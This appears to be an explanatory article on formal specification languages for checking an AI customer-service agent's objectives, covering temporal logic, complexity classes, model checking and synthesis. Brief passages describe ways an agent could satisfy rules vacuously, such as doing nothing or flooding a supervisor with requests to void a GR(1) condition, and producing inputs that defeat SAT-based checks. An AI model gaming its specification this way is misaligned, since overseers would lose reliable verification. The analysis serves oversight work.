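# Choosing specification languages for AI objectives that stay checkable

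## What makes an AI's objective checkable?

A specification is a formal statement of what a system must or must not do. Engineers have long written specifications for circuits, protocols and railway signals, in languages exact enough that a program can decide whether a behaviour conforms. AI researchers have adopted many of these languages to state the objective a system is trained towards or limits on what it may do. The overseer is the person, institution or trusted program that checks whether the system complies. The choice of language determines which intentions the overseer can write down and how much computation the check will need.

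### One agent, eight intentions

An online shop might hand its customer service to an AI agent that reads customer records, sends email and issues refunds. A run, which papers often call a trace, is one history of the agent's states and actions. A run may end, or it may go on for ever if nobody plans to switch the service off.

Formal languages do not work on the raw history. The overseer first picks a stock of atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no facts about one moment of a run, such as "the agent issues a refund". A labelling function then decides which of them are true at each moment. A short run might come out like this:

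| Moment | What happens | True atomic propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken | complaint |
| 1 | The agent opens the customer's record | none |
| 2 | A supervisor approves a refund | approval |
| 3 | The agent issues the refund | refund |
| 4 | The agent emails the customer | answer |

The check uses only the last column, which omits the kettle, the tone of the email and the size of the refund. An overseer who cares about large refunds therefore needs another proposition for them. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines the labelling function as a classifier that maps each state to a truth value for every proposition. A line of code that reads the payment system can label "refund", but labelling "answer" may require a learned model, and no later proof can correct that model's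 errors.

The overseer of this agent has eight intentions:

1. Approval: no refund before a human approves one.
2. Reply: every complaint eventually gets an answer.
3. Quota: never more refunds than approvals.
4. Privacy: no sensitive record goes to an outsider.
5. Trade-off: the agent does as well as possible on whichever of speed and accuracy is worse.
6. Shutdown: the overseer can always still stop the agent.
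7. Same conduct: the agent acts alike whether or not someone is testing it.
8. Honesty: the agent never leads the overseer to believe what it knows to be false.

These items are quite different formally, although they look alike in English. Approval and Quota are similar, but a single approval satisfies Approval permanently, however many refunds follow, while Quota needs a running count with no upper limit. Privacy is a ban, but its scope depends on who counts as an outsider, which is unclear for someone like the customer's accountant. Trade-off ranks ways of working and gives no yes-or-no answer for a given run. For example, an agent that scores 0.9 on speed and 0.4 on accuracy ranks below one that scores 0.6 and 0.5. Shutdown concerns what the overseer could do, even when nobody uses the stop button. Same conduct compares one run with another, and Honesty depends on what two parties know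 and believe.

### The tasks that "checking" covers

The simplest check on a specification is whether it is consistent, meaning that at least one run satisfies it. Suppose a manager combines Reply with a second rule, that the agent must never send email, and email is the only way to answer a complaint. The two rules are consistent, because a run in which nobody complains satisfies both. Adding a third requirement, that at least one complaint arrives, makes the set contradictory.

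One specification implies another when every run that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Quota implies Approval because, if refunds never outnumber approvals, the first refund cannot come before the first approval. Approval does not imply Quota, since a run with one approval followed by two refunds satisfies Approval but violates Quota. Overseers need to check implication to drop redundant rules, or to show that the shop's own rules guarantee what a regulator demands. In any language with "and" and "not", checking implication reduces to checking consistency, since A implies B exactly when no run satisfies "A and not B".

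Run checking decides whether one recorded run of an actual agent satisfies the specification. Model checking decides whether every possible run of a modelled system does. Geatti and Montanari (2023), in *The Safety Fragment of Temporal Logics on Infinite Sequences*, contrast this exhaustive exploration with testing, which can miss a fatal bug in behaviour nobody tried. Exhaustive exploration may have to cover a very large number of states, since a model with 40 yes-or-no variables can have more than a trillion. Where the system is too complex to model, or the overseer cannot observe parts of it, Geatti and Montanari point to monitoring instead, in which a program reads the run as it unfolds.

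Synthesis, the most demanding task, requires building a system that satisfies the specification whatever its environment does. This may be impossible even when the specification is consistent. The manager's two rules, that every complaint gets an answer and that no email ever goes out, are consistent because both hold if no customer complains. But customers decide whether to complain, so no agent can guarantee that both rules will hold.

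A specification language can therefore make one task easy and another impossible. Run checking examines a run that already exists, while consistency checking searches through all possible runs, and synthesis has to find a response to every move the environment might make. Suppose the overseer writes each specification as an ordinary computer script that reads a finite log and prints "pass" or "fail". Auditing yesterday's log then only requires executing the script. But a script could ignore the log's contents and use its length as a budget of steps, simulating some other program for that many steps and printing "pass" only if the program has halted by then. The script always finishes promptly, but some log passes exactly when the other program eventually halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide that for every program. So nobody can write a general consistency checker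 that determines, before deployment, whether two such scripts clash, and the same argument rules out a general implication checker.

### Safety, liveness and finite horizons

Properties of runs also differ in when we can get evidence about them. Approval is a safety property, which means that every violation shows at some finite point in the run and nothing that happens later can undo it. For Approval, that point is the first unapproved refund. Quota and Privacy are safety properties too. "Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't have to involve preventing harm, so "the agent never sends email on a Tuesday" is also a safety property.

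The objective "every complaint eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property, meaning that any finite run can be extended to satisfy it. A finite log can't prove a violation, because the agent could still answer every outstanding complaint later. It can't prove compliance either, because a future complaint might never be answered.

A finite-horizon property can always be decided from a fixed number of moments at the start of a run. Under the definition Yang and colleagues use, a property is finite-horizon if there is some *H* such that any two infinite runs with the same first *H* moments get the same verdict. "The agent sends a greeting within the first three moments" is an example.

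A property belongs to another class, easily confused with liveness because it sounds similar, if a finite piece of the run is enough to establish success. Geatti and Montanari call this class co-safety, and Yang and colleagues call it "guarantee". "The agent sends a welcome email at some point" is both co-safety and liveness. Reply is liveness but not co-safety. The greeting rule is co-safety but not liveness, since an agent that has missed the third moment cannot make up for it. The finite-horizon properties are exactly those that are both safety and co-safety.

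Many practical rules combine safety and liveness. In the rule "No refund until a human approves one, and a human eventually approves one", the first part is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of single runs can be split into these two parts.

Each type has its own loophole. An agent can satisfy Approval, Quota and Privacy by doing nothing, and it can satisfy Reply by answering complaints after nine years. The usual fix for Reply is a deadline, such as two days per complaint. This turns Reply into a safety property, because a missed deadline is visible in the log. Reply still has no finite horizon, since new complaints can keep arriving. The deadline also departs from the original intention, because a careful answer on the third day now counts as a violation.

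This scheme judges one run at a time, so it cannot cover the other four intentions. Trade-off ranks policies, and a single run does not contain enough information to judge Shutdown, Same conduct or Honesty.

### Expressive power and succinctness

Two languages have the same expressive power when every set of runs definable in one is definable in the other. This is common, and Geatti and Montanari list several formalisms for infinite runs that define the same sets, including a kind of regular expression, a kind of finite-state machine and a logic with quantifiers over sets of moments. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", can define only some of these sets.

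Succinctness concerns how long a specification has to be. Take the property "the tenth-from-last moment of the log contains an approval". A deterministic finite-state machine must track whether each of the last ten moments had an approval, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A nondeterministic machine can guess which moment is the tenth from last and then count to the end, which takes only 11 states. If "tenth" is changed to "fiftieth", the deterministic machine needs more than a quadrillion states and the nondeterministic one needs 51. Both kinds of machine have the same expressive power on finite runs.

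Complexity theorists measure the work of checking relative to the length of the input, so a terse specification language looks harder to check than a long-winded one even where the total work is the same. An overseer who translates a short specification into a longer one to make checking easier may therefore save no work overall.

### Complexity classes

A complexity class groups problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the length *n* of the input. For an overseer, the input is the specification and the log or model to be checked against it.

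P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*². Checking Approval on a log is in P and takes at most linear time, because the algorithm reads the log once and stops at the first refund or approval.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers come with short evidence that a polynomial-time program can check. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is also in NP. It is the problem of deciding whether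 rules built from yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not" are consistent, and the evidence is an assignment of values that makes every rule true.

coNP is the mirror image: here the "no" answers have short evidence. "Does this yes-or-no rule imply that one?" belongs to coNP, because a single counterexample refutes the implication. Much of what overseers want has this shape. A breach of the rules is easy to exhibit once someone has found it, but it is much less clear what short piece of evidence would show that no breach is possible.

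PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Solving sliding-block puzzles on boards of any size is one example, because a solver can reuse that much memory throughout, even though the shortest solution may take exponentially many moves. Checking whether an agent described by *n* yes-or-no variables can ever reach a forbidden state is a similar problem.

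EXPTIME allows time that grows like 2 to the power of a polynomial in *n*. Chess on an *n*-by-*n* board is in this class if no rule cuts long games short. 2EXPTIME allows time whose exponent itself grows exponentially. Planning reaches this level when actions have uncertain outcomes and the planner sees only part of the world. With *n* yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ possible situations. The planner has to track which set of situations it might be in, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) such sets. For *n* = 10, *n*² is 100, 2ⁿ is 1,024, and 2^(2ⁿ) has 309 digits.

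Undecidable problems are harder than all of these, since no algorithm can solve every instance, however long it runs. Turing's halting problem is the standard example, and checking whether the overseer's scripts are consistent is at least as hard.

A problem is hard for a class when every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete when it is also in the class. SAT is complete for NP, so a fast algorithm for SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

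All of this concerns the worst case, which is how the computation needed for the hardest input of each length grows, so a typical specification need not be difficult. Fortnow remarks in the same Computational Complexity post that P ≠ NP could be true while SAT solvers work well on the problems people care about. P could also equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. An overseer should probably be careful about relying on the success of SAT solvers. They do well in practice because real inputs tend to have helpful structure, and an AI system that helps design what the overseer checks could produce inputs without that structure, accidentally or deliberately.

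### Which separations are theorems

P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, PSPACE in EXPTIME, and EXPTIME in 2EXPTIME; coNP also lies between P and PSPACE. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that enough extra time always lets programs solve more problems, so P differs from EXPTIME and EXPTIME differs from 2EXPTIME. The proof for P and EXPTIME uses a program D that takes the text of any program as input, simulates that program on its own text for 2ⁿ steps, and gives the opposite answer. D runs in exponential time. If some polynomial-time program always agreed with D, it would finish within 2ⁿ steps on its own text (lengthened with blank lines if necessary), and D would give the opposite answer, which is a contradiction. So a problem that is complete for EXPTIME provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

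Since P and EXPTIME differ, P must differ from NP, NP from PSPACE, or PSPACE from EXPTIME, but nobody has proved which. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, described P versus NP as still open in its entry for 3 December 2026. P versus PSPACE appears to be open as well. A proof that they are equal would also have settled P versus NP, by showing that those two are equal. A proof that they differ would need a way to separate ordinary complexity classes, and Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 24 November 2026) that the newest breakthrough does not provide one.

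That breakthrough was a proof, first from Anthropic and hours later from OpenAI, that VP and VNP differ. These are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, defined using circuits that add and multiply numbers rather than manipulate bits as ordinary circuits do. The Anthropic proof shows that the permanent, a close relative of the determinant, needs circuits of size $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ for an *n*-by-*n* matrix, which grows faster than any polynomial. Fortnow cautions that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. A fast randomised test can tell whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, while the matching question for ordinary circuits is NP-complete.

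A surprise in the other direction had come in October, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes time at least $2^{cn}$ on *n* variables for some constant *c* > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is a polynomial times $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, with a computer-checked proof. The new bounds are still far above polynomial, so they don't refute P ≠ NP, but the many finer lower bounds that researchers had derived from the hypothesis have lost their support.

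The algorithm has not made anything faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own parameters to calculate that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method used in today's SAT solvers.

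How far to trust the remaining conjectures depends partly on how similar ones have fared. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow thought it unlikely that anyone would soon disprove a group of strong assumptions, including a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That version was disproved ten years later. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a private note from two years earlier on why its author believed three conjectures. Two of them, on the exact exponents for finding three numbers that sum to zero and for finding shortest paths in a network, have since turned out false. The third was P ≠ NP, which the note's author already considered better supported because a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, while no comparable theorem supported the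 other two.

Experts have hardly changed their views on whether P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports that his confidence fell from 97% to 95% after the October refutation and rose to 96% after VP ≠ VNP (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). They disagree about when a proof will come. Fortnow does not expect one in his lifetime "by man or machine", whereas Aaronson feels that one "is not far" (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026).

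An overseer can therefore rely on some hardness results more than others. If a checking task is complete for EXPTIME or 2EXPTIME, no polynomial-time algorithm can handle every case. If it is complete for NP, coNP or PSPACE, the completeness is proven, but the conclusion that no fast method exists rests on a conjecture, though one considerably better supported than those disproved in 2026.

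## What does it cost to check a goal written in linear temporal logic?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) lists robot missions, business compliance rules, planning and reinforcement learning among the current uses of LTL.

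### Approval and Reply as formulas

An LTL formula is true or false at each moment of a run, and a run satisfies the formula if it is true at moment 0. Atomic propositions are the simplest formulas, and larger ones use these operators:

| Formula | Name | True at a moment if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at the next moment |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every moment before that |
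| F φ | eventually | φ is true now or later |
| G φ | always | φ is true now and at every later moment |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true, or φ stays true for ever |

Only X and U are basic. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, and W combines U and G. Approval, the rule that no refund comes before a human approves one, becomes

¬refund W approval

and Reply becomes

G(complaint → F answer).

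The approval formula needs the weak until because the strong until, U, would also require an approval to arrive eventually. An agent whose supervisor never approves anything would then violate the formula through no fault of its own.

The Reply formula is weaker than the English sentence. If three customers complain on Monday and the agent emails one of them on Tuesday, "answer" is true on Tuesday, which satisfies the formula for all three complaints. An overseer could use separate propositions for each customer, but then the formula gets longer with every new customer. First-order LTL avoids this with variables that stand for objects, as in ∀x G(complaint(x) → F answer(x)). But consistency in this logic is undecidable in general, and Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2024), in *A general automata model for first-order temporal logics (extended version)*, point out that no program can even list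 all the consistent sentences. The per-customer version of Reply is in the monodic fragment, where each temporal subformula has at most one free variable. Geatti and colleagues give a new proof that this fragment is decidable on finite runs, at least when every predicate describes a single object, as here. "Whoever complains first gets the first answer" is outside the fragment because it compares two customers over time.

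### Searching for a run that breaks the rule

Model checkers for LTL look for a counterexample. Suppose a toy model of the agent has four states. In *idle*, the agent waits for a complaint, possibly for ever. When one arrives, the agent moves to *new complaint* and then to *checking*, where it reads records. It can then keep checking or move to *answering*, which leads back to *idle*.

To check Reply on this model, the program first negates the formula, which gives F(complaint ∧ G ¬answer). A run violates Reply exactly when it satisfies this negation, meaning that at some moment a complaint arrives and no answer ever follows.

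The program then translates the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an infinite run and accepts it if some choice of moves takes the machine through an accepting state infinitely often. Two states are enough here. The machine can stay in *watching* whatever it reads. When it reads a moment with a complaint and no answer, it can also move to *alarmed*, the accepting state. It stays there as long as no answer comes and has no available move if one does.

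Next, the program runs the model and the automaton side by side. Each combined state is a pair such as (*checking*, *alarmed*), and there are 4 × 2 = 8 pairs.

The last step is to search the pairs for a path from the start to a loop that passes through an accepting state. The toy model has such a path, in which a complaint arrives, the automaton moves to *alarmed*, and the agent keeps checking records forever. The program reports this run as a counterexample, and the designer might respond by capping the number of checks. Searching only for paths that end in a loop is enough, because if a finite model has any violation, it has one of this form. If the search finds none, every run of the model satisfies Reply.

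Approval is easier to check because it is a safety property. Its negation is ¬approval U (refund ∧ ¬approval), and the program only has to search for a path that reaches an unapproved refund, without looking for loops.

### Where the exponential comes from

For a longer formula, each automaton state records which parts of the formula should hold from the present moment on. A formula with *n* parts allows up to 2ⁿ combinations, so the automaton can have about 2ⁿ states. The search takes time proportional to the number of pairs of model and automaton states, which makes it linear in the size of the model and exponential in the length of the formula. *LTL Fragments are Hard for Standard Parameterisations* (Lück and Meier, 2015) attributes this observation to Orna Lichtenstein and Pnueli, who considered the exponential factor tolerable because in practice the model is much larger than the formula.

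The search needs much less memory than time. A program can generate pairs as it goes and store only the current pair, the accepting pair it must return to, and a step counter. This takes a polynomial number of bits if the program can guess each move correctly, and a 1970 theorem by Walter Savitch shows that squaring the memory removes the need to guess. LTL model checking is therefore in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, because a formula of polynomial length can require a run to list, step by step, the memory contents of a computer with *n* memory cells.

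Checking a formula can be hard even when the model is very small. Lück and Meier describe a construction, due to Sistla and Clarke, that turns SAT into a question about runs. Take a set of rules over 20 yes-or-no variables, each of the form "L₁ or L₂ or L₃", where each L is a variable or its negation. Each run of the model passes through 20 forks in a row, and at each fork it visits either a state that makes the variable true or one that makes it false. The model has 41 states but more than a million runs, one for each assignment of values. The formula has one part for each rule, F¬L₁ ∧ F¬L₂ ∧ F¬L₃, which is true when the run breaks that rule, and the parts are joined by "or". Every run satisfies the formula exactly when every assignment breaks some rule, which means that the rules are inconsistent. No state in this model has more than two successors. If no state had more than one, there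 would be only one run, and a polynomial-time algorithm could check it.

For a model with a million states and a formula of size 20, the bound is 2²⁰ × 10⁶, or about a trillion pairs. At ten million pairs a second, the search could take 29 hours. Doubling the size of the model raises this to 58 hours, while doubling the size of the formula raises it to about 3,500 years. Ordinary formulas usually stay far below these upper limits. The automaton for Reply's negation has two states, so checking Reply on the same model involves two million pairs and takes a fraction of a second.

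The size of the model is the more common obstacle, since each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Designers normally describe an agent by its variables, so checking time that is linear in the number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

### Checking one log

Run checking avoids the search altogether, since there is only one run. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2012), in *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic with Past and Bounds*, describe the standard method, which starts at the end of the log and works backwards. At each moment, the program can compute the value of each subformula in constant time from the values one moment later. For example, φ U ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next moment. On the log of the broken kettle, the program fills in this table from the bottom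 row up:

| Moment | True propositions | F answer | Reply formula | Approval formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | complaint | true | true | true |
| 1 | none | true | true | true |
| 2 | approval | true | true | true |
| 3 | refund | true | true | false |
| 4 | answer | true | true | true |

Each rule's verdict is its value at moment 0, so the log satisfies both rules. The "false" at moment 3 only means that a run beginning at the refund, with no approval before it, would violate Approval.

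Checking a log of 10,000 steps against a formula of size 20 takes 200,000 such updates, which a laptop can do in about a millisecond. The worst case for the million-state model takes roughly five million times as much work.

Evaluating a finite log changes what Reply means. The formula F answer is true only if the answer comes before the log ends, so a complaint that arrives one minute before midnight and is still unanswered at midnight makes the day's log fail. An operator with a deadline, such as "within 500 steps", gives a fairer verdict on every complaint whose deadline has passed by the end of the log.

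Run checking can also be parallelised efficiently. With polynomially many processors, the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Each row of the table depends on the row below it, so the rows can't simply be computed all at once. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner avoid this problem by treating the formula as a tree and collapsing many of its branches at once. Their result also covers operators about the past and operators with deadlines, even though each of these can make formulas exponentially shorter. *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking* (Bundala and Ouaknine, 2014) extends the result to Metric Temporal Logic, where a rule can require a response within a range of clock times.

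Small changes to the language can lose this advantage. Bundala and Ouaknine show that adding "exclusive or" to LTL makes run checking P-complete, so it is as hard to parallelise as any problem in P. LTL can already express "exclusive or" through "and", "or" and "not", but only by writing each side twice, so nested uses become very long. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner note that checking is also P-complete for star-free regular expressions, which define exactly the same sets of finite runs as LTL. The difference would hardly matter to an overseer checking ordinary logs on a single processor.

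### Giving up operators to make model checking cheaper

Model checking is hard because of the formula, so an overseer might try to save work by leaving out some operators. Sistla and Clarke settled the main cases in 1985. *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2008) restates their theorem that deciding whether some run of a model satisfies a formula is NP-complete if F is the only temporal operator, and PSPACE-complete with F and X together or with U alone. An overseer wants to know whether every run complies, so the results apply to the negated formula, which changes NP-complete to coNP-complete and leaves PSPACE-complete as it is. Reply is in the coNP fragment because it uses only F and G, and G can be written as ¬F¬. Approval needs a form of U, which puts it in the PSPACE fragment.

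Dropping temporal operators therefore doesn't make the problem solvable in polynomial time, unless P = NP. Bauland and colleagues also restricted the Boolean connectives. They found that for almost every combination of connectives and temporal operators, the problem is either NP-hard or in NL, a class inside P whose typical problem is to decide whether one point in a network can be reached from another. They left open only some combinations involving "exclusive or".

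The boundary between easy and hard combinations of operators is irregular. Checking formulas with U is NP-hard even without any connectives. F with "and" is also NP-hard, since F a ∧ F b ∧ F c requires one run to visit three places, and reaching one may block the way to another. F with "or" is easy because one visit is enough. G with "or" is also easy, even when F is added, although its symmetry with F and "and" might suggest that it would be hard.

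The overseer checks the negated formula, in which "and" and "or" are swapped. The tractable rules include those that combine G with F, or G with X, using only "and". Conditions on a single moment can be arbitrarily complicated, because the labelling function can turn each one into a new proposition.

Many rules can still be written. Privacy is G ¬leak, provided the labelling function can decide what counts as a leak. An overseer can join hundreds of such bans with "and". "The agent returns to *idle* again and again" is GF idle, and "the agent eventually settles on one template for good" is FG settled. The excluded rules are mostly those in which what the agent must do at one moment depends on another moment, including Reply and Approval as written above.

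But the overseer can rewrite both by adding variables to the model. If *approved* becomes true at the first approval and stays true, Approval becomes G(refund → approved), which is a condition on single moments. If *outstanding* becomes true when a complaint arrives without an answer, and false whenever an answer arrives, Reply becomes GF ¬outstanding, which means that infinitely many moments have no complaint outstanding. Both formulas are now in tractable fragments. However, each new variable can double the number of states, so twenty of them can make the model about a million times larger, and the 2²⁰ factor for a formula of size 20 has moved into the model. The overseer must also trust the code that updates the variables.

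### Synthesis has to cope with an unknown future

Model checking checks a finished design, while synthesis has to find a design that works whatever customers and supervisors do. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The overseer separates the propositions the agent controls, such as "refund", from those the environment controls, such as "complaint". A program translates the formula into an automaton, makes it deterministic, and treats the result as a game that the agent wins if the run satisfies the formula. A winning strategy for this game serves as the agent's program.

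Model checking does not need a deterministic automaton. The automaton for Reply's negation moves to *alarmed* on a guess that no answer will ever come, which is harmless because the checker can choose the whole run. An agent must act before its customers make their later moves, so it needs an automaton whose state depends only on what has happened so far. Removing the guesses can add a second exponential to the automaton's size, because the new automaton must track every state the old one might be in. For a formula of size 20, a bound of 2^(2²⁰) states is a number with 315,653 digits.

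Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so any general method must take doubly exponential time in the worst case. This lower bound doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

Synthesis for LTL on finite runs, usually written LTLf, is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same worst case as for LTL on infinite runs, but it performs much better in practice. Automata on finite runs can be made deterministic by a simple procedure and have a unique smallest form, and Hausmann and colleagues report that the deterministic automaton is often smaller than the original. According to Weinhuber and colleagues, LTLf synthesis is now approaching the performance of model checking, which industry has used for years. The drawback is that the overseer must give the task an end, which suits "resolve this ticket" better than "run the help desk".

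### The GR(1) fragment

Hausmann and colleagues name two major successes in synthesis, LTLf and a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment keeps to its rules, the agent keeps to its own". Each side's rules can fix how a run starts, restrict how each moment can lead to the next, and require conditions to hold again and again. For the shop, the environment's rule might be GF decision (the supervisor keeps making decisions), and the agent's rule might be GF ¬outstanding.

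Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar showed in 2006 how to solve these games in time proportional to the cube of the number of states in the game graph. The graph can have a state for every combination of truth values, so 20 propositions can give a million states. The time can therefore still grow exponentially with the number of propositions, but not doubly exponentially.

GR(1) has no direct way to require that something eventually stops for good, such as "after some point the agent asks no more questions". An agent may also be able to satisfy a GR(1) specification by making its "if" condition false. For example, if the condition requires the supervisor to make decisions, an agent that prevents any decision, perhaps by flooding the supervisor with requests, satisfies the specification without answering a single complaint. An overseer who writes such a specification should check whether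 the agent can influence the "if" condition.

### Formulas about the past

Many rules are easier to state in terms of the past. LTL with past adds Y φ ("φ was true at the previous moment"), φ S ψ ("φ has been true since ψ was"), O φ ("φ has been true at least once") and H φ ("φ has been true all along"). The rule that a refund needs prior approval becomes G(refund → O approval). *A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata* (Azzopardi, Lidell and Piterman, 2024) gives the example of a rule that *p* should occur if and only if *q* and *r* have each occurred by then. With past operators this is G(p ↔ O q ∧ O r), whereas a formula with only future operators has to spell out the possible orders of *q* and *r*. The past operators don't let LTL define any new sets of runs, but they can shorten formulas exponentially, and model checking remains PSPACE-complete.

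Synthesis takes less computation when formulas refer only to the past. A program can work out whether O approval is true now from whether there is an approval now and whether O approval was true a moment ago. It needs only one bit per subformula, such as the variable *approved* from the earlier rewriting, and the update is deterministic. With *n* subformulas there are about 2ⁿ combinations of bits, so the deterministic automaton has exponential rather than doubly exponential size. For a formula of size 20, that means about a million states instead of the number with 315,653 digits.

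Pure-past LTL, or PPLTL, can define the same sets of finite runs as LTLf. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, extend both languages to runs that may never end. A formula in the extended languages takes a property of finite runs and requires it to hold for every beginning of the infinite run (∀), for at least one (∃), for infinitely many (∀∃), or for all but finitely many (∃∀). "And", "or" and "not" can combine these requirements. Both shop rules have short versions in PPLTL+. Approval is

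∀(refund → O approval)

and Reply is

∀∃((¬complaint S answer) ∨ H ¬complaint).

The formula for Reply requires infinitely many moments at which either no complaint has come since the last answer or none has come at all. This condition expresses as a formula what the *outstanding* variable tracks.

LTLf+ and PPLTL+ can define the same sets of infinite runs as LTL, but Aminof and colleagues find different costs:

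| Language | Model checking | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| LTLf+ | EXPSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| PPLTL+ | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Model checking LTLf+ can require an exponential amount of memory (EXPSPACE), so an overseer who mainly wants model checking would be better off with plain LTL. PPLTL+ has the same complexity as LTL for model checking, and its complexity for synthesis is one exponential lower.

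That doesn't make LTL synthesis easier, because the formula may grow in translation. Aminof and colleagues note that translating from LTLf to PPLTL, or back, can make a formula at least exponentially longer in the worst case. No general polynomial-time translation from LTL to PPLTL+ can exist, since it would put LTL synthesis, which is 2EXPTIME-complete, in EXPTIME. The overseer benefits only if the intentions are short when stated in terms of the past. Approval and Reply are short, and rules about permission and record-keeping probably tend to be, because they make what the agent may do now depend on what has already happened.

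Hausmann and colleagues produced the first synthesis programs for the two languages in 2025. On a small problem in which a robot must repeatedly visit one place and then another, their solvers finished within a few milliseconds on a laptop. They also calculated that one of their methods takes time proportional to *k*! · *N*^(*k*+2) · 2^*d*, where *N* is the number of states in the game graph, *k* is the number of requirements of the ∀∃ or ∃∀ kind, and *d* is the number of the ∀ or ∃ kind. An extra ban at most doubles this time, whereas an extra rule like Reply multiplies it by more than *N*. The larger tests used regular families of artificial formulas, such as binary counters and repeated patterns. They show which solver scales better on those patterns, but are little evidence of how the solvers would handle a specification with fifty unrelated business rules.

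Overseers who already have specifications in LTL can use the translation to LTLf+ that Weinhuber and colleagues published in 2026. It first puts the formula into a normal form, which may be exponentially longer, and then translates each part in linear time. Going from LTL to a deterministic automaton is still doubly exponential, but the translation lets overseers use the tools for finite runs, including the procedure that shrinks an automaton to its smallest form.

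### Every second step

LTL cannot express every finite-state rule about a single run. Suppose the overseer wants the agent to write an audit entry at moments 0, 2, 4 and so on, and allows entries in between. Pierre Wolper showed in 1983 that no LTL formula expresses this rule.

The obvious attempts are too strict. The formula entry ∧ G(entry ↔ X ¬entry) makes entries alternate with gaps, which rules out the extra entries. The formula entry ∧ G(entry → XX entry) allows an entry at moment 1, but then requires one at every later odd moment.

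Wolper's proof uses runs in which the agent writes an entry at every moment except one. Such a run violates the rule exactly when the gap is at an even moment. Wolper proved that an LTL formula with *n* uses of X has the same truth value on all such runs whose gap comes after moment *n*. The uses of X reach only a fixed number of steps ahead, and the other operators can express that there is a gap but not whether an even or an odd number of moments came before it. So every formula gives the wrong verdict on some of these runs.

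A two-state machine can check the rule, since it only has to remember whether the present moment is even or odd. The overseer can also stay within LTL by adding a proposition *tick* that is true at moment 0 and alternates from then on, and writing the rule as G(tick → entry). Excluding such rules isn't what makes LTL efficient to check. Aminof and colleagues remark that their results carry over to all finite-state properties of infinite runs if richer languages replace LTLf and PPLTL.

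Quota, the rule that refunds never outnumber approvals, is a harder case. It requires a running count with no upper limit, which neither an extra proposition nor any fixed number of states can keep. An overseer who wants to stay with LTL has to cap the count, for example by allowing at most ten unused approvals at a time.

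## What does it cost to reason about the concepts a rule mentions?

In LTL the privacy rule is G ¬leak, and the labelling function determines which emails count as leaks. That depends on what makes a record sensitive and who is an outsider. For a shop, these criteria tend to be scattered across contracts, policies and data-protection law. Description logics are languages for writing such criteria as definitions, so that a program can work out what follows from all of them together.

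### Defining a leak in EL

A description logic starts from names for concepts, such as Courier, and names for relations between two things, such as *attaches*, which links an email to its attachments. EL is one of the simplest description logics in practical use. Kriegel (2018), in *The Distributive, Graded Lattice of EL Concept Descriptions and Its Neighborhood Relation*, gives its standard definition, which has these ways of building descriptions:

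| Description | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ⊤ | everything |
| C ⊓ D | whatever is both a C and a D |
| ∃r.C | whatever has the relation r to at least one C |

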